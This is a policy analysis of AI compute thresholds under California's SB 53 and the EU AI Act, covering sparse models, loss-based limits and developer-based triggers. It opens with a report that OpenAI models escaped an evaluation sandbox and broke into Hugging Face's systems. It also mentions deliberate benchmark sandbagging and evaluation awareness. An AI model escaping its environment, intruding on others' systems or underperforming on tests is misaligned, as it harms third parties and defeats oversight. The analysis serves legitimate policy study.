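In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, and the public learned the details from the companies and outside investigators. At first, this seemed to be an example of what the American threshold misses.

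The duty to report applies only if the incident both involves a model above the compute threshold and counts as a critical safety incident.

Officials attributed the outcome to the second condition. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later told the same outlet that the law is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which indicates that "threshold" referred to the type of event, not to training compute.

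Under the law, reportable incidents are those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages, according to the California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model also counts if it happens outside an evaluation. The break-in caused none of the listed harms. It also began in an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

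The definition of an incident was therefore enough to keep the event outside the reporting duty. OpenAI said the event involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. If either was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would also have excluded that model from the law, but the explanations from the emergency office and in the press do not give the training compute for either.

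Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of harm that triggers an incident report. If she meant compute, her claim would be hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's statement in October 2025, shortly after the governor signed the bill, that recent models from OpenAI and xAI were above 10^26.

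The proposed remedies address the same problem. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The state's own recommendations of November 2026 also include expanded incident reporting, along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

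State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had more ways to trigger the state's involvement. Since SB 1047 also used a compute threshold, the comparison suggests that the duties attached to a threshold can matter more than exactly where it is set. If California had lowered SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else, OpenAI still would not have had to report the break-in.

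The incident is poor evidence for a sparsity loophole, because an equally capable dense model, trained with several times as many operations, could have done the same thing under the same law without triggering a report.

### The proposal to lower the American threshold

Anthropic would prefer to address the gap that McCandlish described by lowering the American threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Nesov estimates that the Opus 4 models took about seven times the lower amount to train, so the change would cover them if that estimate is roughly right.

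Cutting the threshold tenfold would more than offset the compute that sparsity is likely to save. Even if sparsity made training compute 7 times as effective, the most capable sparse model below the new threshold would be weaker than the most capable dense model below today's threshold. The cut would also apply to dense models, whether or not anyone still wanted to train them at that scale.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed lower threshold of 10^25 operations on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would apply to developers of much less capable ones. He argued that this would impose costs on smaller developers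 and give an advantage to well-funded companies, which could absorb the expense more easily.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller training runs. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, €1 million of compliance work adds roughly 6 percent to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations, but less than 1 percent to one of 10^26. The added cost would matter to a company near the lower threshold, especially if it had to hire people to do the work.

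But a revenue test can remove much of this burden. The existing state laws already use one for the heavier duties, and Anthropic's proposal is also aimed at large developers. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from the heavier duties if lawmakers kept such a test. It might still have to meet the lighter ones, such as publishing a transparency report, unless lawmakers restricted those to large companies too.

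The revenue test, meant to spare small firms, also spares those that train powerful models, and efficient designs make such models easier for small firms to train. A company with DeepSeek's theoretical revenue of early 2025, for example, would avoid the heavier duties even if its model exceeded the lower threshold.

The hundredfold gap in Sacks's argument also applies only to the largest models. McCandlish's statement, made four days later, implies that some frontier models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A compute total between 10^25 and 10^26 doesn't by itself show that a model is too weak to matter, because Anthropic's products seem to include counterexamples.

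Companies that sell in Europe would have less new work to do than the objection suggests, because their models above 10^25 already fall under the European systemic-risk duties. An American threshold at the same level would add state paperwork and new penalties, but these companies could reuse much of their safety work. Firms that operate only in the United States would have to do all of that work from scratch.

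Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a lower threshold would also cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. They also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run, which would keep the number of covered models steadier. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, they expect it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

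The largest run, however, used about 10^27 operations, so a moving threshold of that kind would now sit at 10^26 and would miss the same Claude models as the present one. It would also rise with every larger run, while better methods kept reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A moving threshold would limit a regulator's workload but would make the problem McCandlish described worse over time.

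In their advice to the European Commission, Erben and colleagues favour the opposite change, to a threshold of 10^26. If both recommendations were adopted, the EU and the American states would swap thresholds. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the EU has no revenue test and can designate individual models below its threshold, whereas the American proposal would apply only to large developers, under laws that don't let regulators designate models this way.

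California has not settled which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, lists this choice among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so a change in California alone would leave large developers with different obligations in different states for the same model.

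## Whether a filter needs to catch every sparse model

Some capable models will fall below a compute threshold, even if developers choose sparse designs to save money and the largest models exceed the threshold anyway. Defenders of thresholds can accept this, because they argue that a threshold is an easily applied first filter that selects models for closer examination, and that nobody should expect it to measure risk. A filter that misclassifies some models can still be useful, but how useful depends on what happens to those models afterwards.

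### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest version of this argument. Training compute is easy to count but only loosely related to risk, while thorough tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk but take time and money. They therefore recommend using compute first, to identify which developers must notify the regulator and carry out evaluations and a risk assessment. The results then largely determine which safety measures those developers must take. Cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse.

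The first stage needs a measure that is available early. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute beforehand and take precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. Companies that rent out computing hardware can check how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at a low 2024 rental price. A compute threshold therefore exempts most of the developers who could least afford an evaluation.

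Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full ecological assessment. The EPA comparison makes compute thresholds look a little better than they are, because a contaminant's concentration is part of what causes the harm, whereas training compute is several steps removed from it.

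Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Sparsity weakens the link between compute and loss because a sparse model reaches a given loss with fewer operations than a dense one.

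Heim and Koessler also concede that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. President Biden's executive order accounted for this in biology by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler doubt that this works well for specialised biological tools, which need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch those tools would cover many developers.

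Their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is out of date. They made it partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and rarely more than 14 percent. Post-training already accounted for roughly a fifth of the total for DeepSeek's R1, so counting only pre-training would now miss a good deal of the compute.

### An invented case of 100 models

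A filter can flag a harmless model above the threshold (a false positive) or miss a dangerous model below it (a false negative). Evaluators can clear a false positive at the second stage, but a false negative never reaches them.

Suppose that companies release 100 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A dense model needs more than 10^26 operations to acquire the dangerous ability, and 6 of the 10 are dense models above that line. The other 4 are sparse and used less compute:

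| Training compute | Harmless models | Dangerous dense models | Dangerous sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10^26 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| below 10^25 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

The last sparse model would need a compute multiplier above 10, or a very good training method in other respects. Moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Models evaluated | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models evaluated |
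|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 23 | 2 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 39 | 1 | 30 |
| none | 100 | 0 | 90 |

If all 10 dangerous models had been dense, the 10^26 threshold would have caught them all and triggered 5 unnecessary evaluations. But 4 of them are sparse, and the threshold misses those.

Each further reduction in the threshold costs more per dangerous model found. Lowering it to 3 × 10^25 adds 12 evaluations and finds 2 more dangerous models. Lowering it again to 10^25 adds 16 evaluations and finds 1 more, and abolishing it adds 61 and finds the last. At $1 million per evaluation, roughly The Future Society's estimate for complying with the European duties, finding each additional dangerous model costs $6 million at the first step, $16 million at the second and $61 million at the third.

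California's SB 53 treats an incident with more than $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Finding a dangerous model would be worth its cost if it reduced the probability of a $1 billion loss by at least 0.6, 1.6 or 6.1 percentage points respectively. The first two figures seem easy to justify for a model that really is dangerous, but the third is debatable.

Better evaluations cannot make up for a poor filter, because evaluators examine only the models it catches. If they recognise 80 percent of the dangerous models they examine, they will find an average of 4.8 out of 10 with a threshold of 10^26 and 7.2 with a threshold of 10^25. Perfect evaluations would raise the average at 10^26 only to 6.

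A regulator could instead attach lighter duties to a lower threshold. In the invented case, 28 models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, and 3 of them are dangerous. Running short automated tests on all 28 would cost $1.4 million, at $50,000 per model, and only models with worrying results would need a full evaluation. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements belong at higher thresholds. If the short tests were reliable, this approach would find most of the dangerous sparse models cheaply.

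### Early warning and full coverage

How much a false negative matters also depends on the filter's purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary published the month after SB 1047's veto in 2024, would use the filter only to detect dangerous abilities when they first appear. Companies would test models trained with more compute than the existing generation. If the tests found nothing alarming, the government could raise the threshold for the next generation.

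For this purpose, the filter needs to catch only the first model with each dangerous ability. Missing a sparse model that later acquires the same ability with less compute does not undermine the scheme, because the government has already been warned. But the scheme assumes that the first such model will be among those trained with the most compute. This was reasonable in 2024, when the leading language models had consistently had the largest training runs. It is a less safe assumption now that Anthropic has disclosed that some frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

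A threshold can also be used to put safeguards on every dangerous model, which early warning does not do. Knowing that a dangerous ability exists does not protect an unregulated model's parameters from theft or require its developer to report incidents. Transformer leaves this longer-term problem aside.

The time between a warning and the spread of an ability is limited. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 30 months later. If developers also switched from dense to sparse models with a multiplier of 3, and the nine-month figure didn't already include that switch, the interval would shrink to about 16 months.

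The article suggests that society could use this interval to develop safety practices and defences. Sparsity would leave less time for that work. The article also recommends giving regulators a way to update the threshold, which matters more the faster training efficiency improves.

### The European presumption and designation

The EU AI Act comes close to the two-stage system that defenders describe. As Heim and Koessler explain, Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission finds its capabilities or impact equivalent. A model that exceeds 10^25 operations is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A provider that rebuts this presumption under Article 52 can stop the extra evaluations and drop precautions that have proved unnecessary.

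This procedure corrects false positives, and designation can correct false negatives. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include a model's parameter count, the amount and quality of its training data, and its number of users. Parameter count is particularly useful for finding sparse models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, although only Llama exceeds the compute threshold. A developer that reduced the parameter count to avoid attention would lose much of the benefit of the sparse design.

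A provider may also have to notify the Commission without being designated. Article 52 requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold is the most concrete way to establish that. On a natural reading, the provider of a sparse model that matched the best models would have to notify the Commission even if training took fewer than 10^25 operations. But the provider would first have to conclude that its model was among the most advanced, and that standard is vague.

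The Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it. The lower threshold of 10^23 helps because providers of general-purpose models above it already have documentation duties. A sparse model as capable as a dense one at 10^25 would fall below 10^23 only if its compute multiplier were above 100, which is far beyond any published estimate. Such a model should therefore fall under the Act's ordinary rules if its provider offers it in the EU, although those rules require much less than the systemic-risk duties.

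Designation may still come too late. The number of users, for instance, is little help before a model's release. If the model is open-weight, people will have downloaded its parameters by the time the Commission acts, and imposing new duties on the developer will not remove those copies. To prevent this, the Commission would have to use the parameter count and information about the training data before release. The power to designate means the Act can cover sparse models, but it works as a safeguard only if officials use it early.

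### California's fixed threshold

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), officials cannot add a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to the frontier category, and a developer cannot remove a model from that category by showing that it is harmless.

The statute includes a second stage for models above the threshold. A large developer must have a safety framework that describes how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assesses those risks and applies safeguards in response. Compute determines which companies need a framework, and the assessments inform the safeguards. This is similar to Heim and Koessler's design, except that each company sets its own capability thresholds. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold must still produce some reports and assessments, but the law does not prescribe particular safety measures for the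 model.

The legislature chose not to provide a remedy for false negatives. In its findings, it said it wanted to track the most advanced systems while avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. It also narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. Amendments to address opponents' concerns excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

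The same amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, which only the legislature can turn into law. SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update its definition by regulation every year from 2027. If the compute needed to train a model to a given result halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 2.5 during a one-year delay in changing the threshold.

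The case for the American threshold has also changed as training runs have grown. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, 10^26 was above the frontier, and they warned that a threshold there might miss some risky models. The largest runs have since reached about 10^27, so the same threshold now covers the largest current models rather than only future ones. Meanwhile, better training methods have improved the models below it.

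A filter with these gaps can still help the state learn about AI. Ziosi and co-authors describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave society exposed. Reports on the largest models can provide much of that evidence, but they are a biased sample. If highly efficient models fail in different ways, the state could learn about those failures too late.

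California's AI rules may soon cover more companies. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). According to the Governor of California, the resulting recommendations, released in November, propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

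The governor's proposals would not change the 10^26 threshold, but standards for all AI companies would cover a sparse model regardless of its training compute. If the legislature limited independent testing to models that meet the present definition, the same sparse models would still escape it. If it required full testing of every model, the state would face the burden seen in the invented case, where finding the last dangerous model took 61 more evaluations. Light standards for all companies, with fuller testing for models that do unusually well on a short test, would avoid both problems.

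### Objections to using a proxy at all

In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom questioned whether regulation should rely on a threshold based on cost and computation rather than an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", as quoted by Transformer. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047 and relies mainly on transparency, so less depends on the threshold and a crude measure is more acceptable.

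In reply to the veto message, defenders say that someone has to decide which models to evaluate. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of evaluations of models very unlikely to have them, and that many start-ups could not afford it. This is a strong argument against requiring full evaluations of every model, but a much weaker one against short automated tests, which could cover more models without imposing the full cost on every developer.

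Hooker's criticism is harder to answer because it concerns how quickly the relation between compute and risk can change. Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker overlooks the limited function of compute thresholds and misdescribes the existing rules, which mainly require reporting and further scrutiny. This answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, but even a filter has to catch most of the dangerous models, and a fixed threshold will catch fewer as training becomes more efficient and more of them fall below it.

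Epoch AI raises a similar problem when it objects that operations at different stages of training do not contribute equally. Two models with equal totals can differ widely in ability, so any threshold will produce errors in both directions. Epoch AI suggests periodic updates, which would keep the threshold closer to the capabilities lawmakers have in mind but would not remove those errors.

Defenders generally accept that thresholds need updating, but the direction is disputed. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. Reasons to raise it would include evidence that the covered models pose little risk and a growing number of small companies above the threshold. Raising it would reduce false positives, but only lowering it would bring more sparse models into the filter. A promise to update is therefore an incomplete answer unless the regulator also says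 whether it would rather accept more false positives or miss more sparse models.

### Capability tests

Capability tests could supplement the compute count. They measure what a model can do, so a sparse model gets no advantage from its lower operation count. Their main drawback is that a company has to train a model before testing it, which is too late for the regulator to require precautions during training.

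Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might also lower a model's score on a particular benchmark on purpose, without making the model substantially less capable. Using several tests, some of them secret, would make this harder. Auditors could also try to draw out hidden abilities through further training.

A test that requires short answers could underestimate sparse models. Abnar and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps helped them more than it helped dense models. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out a model's full abilities. Evaluators should let a sparse model reason at least as much as it will for its users.

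Some versions of SB 1047 covered models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold. Transformer defends this clause as an acceptable fudge in a fast-changing field. Such a rule would catch an efficient sparse model, although its developer might not know before training whether the law applied. That uncertainty would matter less if this performance test triggered only notification and further testing.

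### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which expresses loss in a different form:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train models beyond a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are more aware of being evaluated. Such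 awareness would make capability tests harder to trust.

A loss threshold handles sparsity well because researchers calculate the compute multiplier by comparing models at equal loss. Suppose a dense model needs 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach a certain loss and a sparse model needs 2 × 10^25, a multiplier of 7. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would catch only the dense model, but a loss threshold would treat the two alike. A loss threshold would also account for compute savings from better data or optimizers. The commentator Tenobrus, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers loss to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency.

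A loss threshold might be slightly too strict for sparse models, because in some experiments sparse models did worse on certain tasks than dense models with the same loss. That would produce false positives, which an evaluation can correct.

Loss works much less well once reinforcement learning is included. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made this point in December 2026 with figures from both companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability:

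| Model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A filter that selected models with a loss below 0.89 would catch GPT-4.5 but miss the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

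Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore a good reason to examine a model, but a high loss is not enough to rule out concern. Training compute has a similar weakness. If training o1 took 10% more operations than the estimated 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, its total would be about 4.2 × 10^25. Both models would be above the European threshold and below the American one, despite their difference in ability.

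Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token will be 1.0 and about 0.72. Regulators could avoid this discrepancy by using a shared text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

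Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project expect that an independent organisation could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily, but they are more concerned about manipulation. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), they give the example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on text containing that letter, because it would give the correct token zero probability.

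Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but other cases could be ambiguous. Larsen and colleagues ask what a regulator should make of a company that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek already did something similar with V3 for ordinary technical reasons. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan believes companies can very easily make their loss figures worse without weakening their models. Faking a compute total is harder because it has to match the hardware records.

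These measurement problems would affect a legal filter as much as a limit on development, but other objections apply mainly to a limit. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Larsen and colleagues worry that companies would accumulate unused algorithmic improvements and then advance very quickly if the cap were lifted. A threshold that triggered only an evaluation would give companies less incentive to do either. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposed cap would be useful with a reasonable independent adjudicator.

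Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for research but wants companies to track other measures too. Faisal lists a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A sparse model would gain no advantage on any of these from having used fewer operations. Kaplan also proposes placing outside auditors inside AI companies, which would require a rule for which companies must admit them.

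### Triggers based on the developer

A rule could select companies by their size or research spending and then cover all their advanced models. A sparse design would not help a large company escape this rule, because it makes a training run cheaper but the company still has to pay for researchers, experiments, data and chips.

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several indicators of this kind alongside training with more than 10^26 operations. These indicators include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and more than 500 workers in AI research, development, safety or deployment. The measure has a separate requirement for the company's AI systems.

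Some of these figures are available before a model's release, which partly answers Transformer's objection that many alternative triggers depend on data that exists only after deployment. But spending is a weak guide to what a particular model can do. A company might spend $500 million on self-driving cars and have no dangerous general-purpose model, but a spending test alone would still flag it.

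Efficient small companies could still fall below a spending test. At the cost per operation implied by DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for training V3, $500 million would pay for about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American compute threshold. That comparison leaves out salaries and research, but a company could clearly train a powerful model without spending $500 million a year. A spending test therefore works better alongside a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

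A law's coverage also depends on whether a developer must exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds or only one. SB 53 requires both for its heavier duties, so a developer below either threshold avoids them. If exceeding either one triggered the duties, they would apply to a large company that trains efficiently and to a small company with a large training run. Such a law would cover many more harmless models, including minor products from large companies.

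California could limit that cost by extending duties only to companies that already have a frontier model. For example, it could require them to report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This would cover Claude models between 10^25 and 10^26 if, as outsiders believe, Anthropic also has models above 10^26. A company whose models were all below 10^26, as DeepSeek's appear to be, would remain outside the law.
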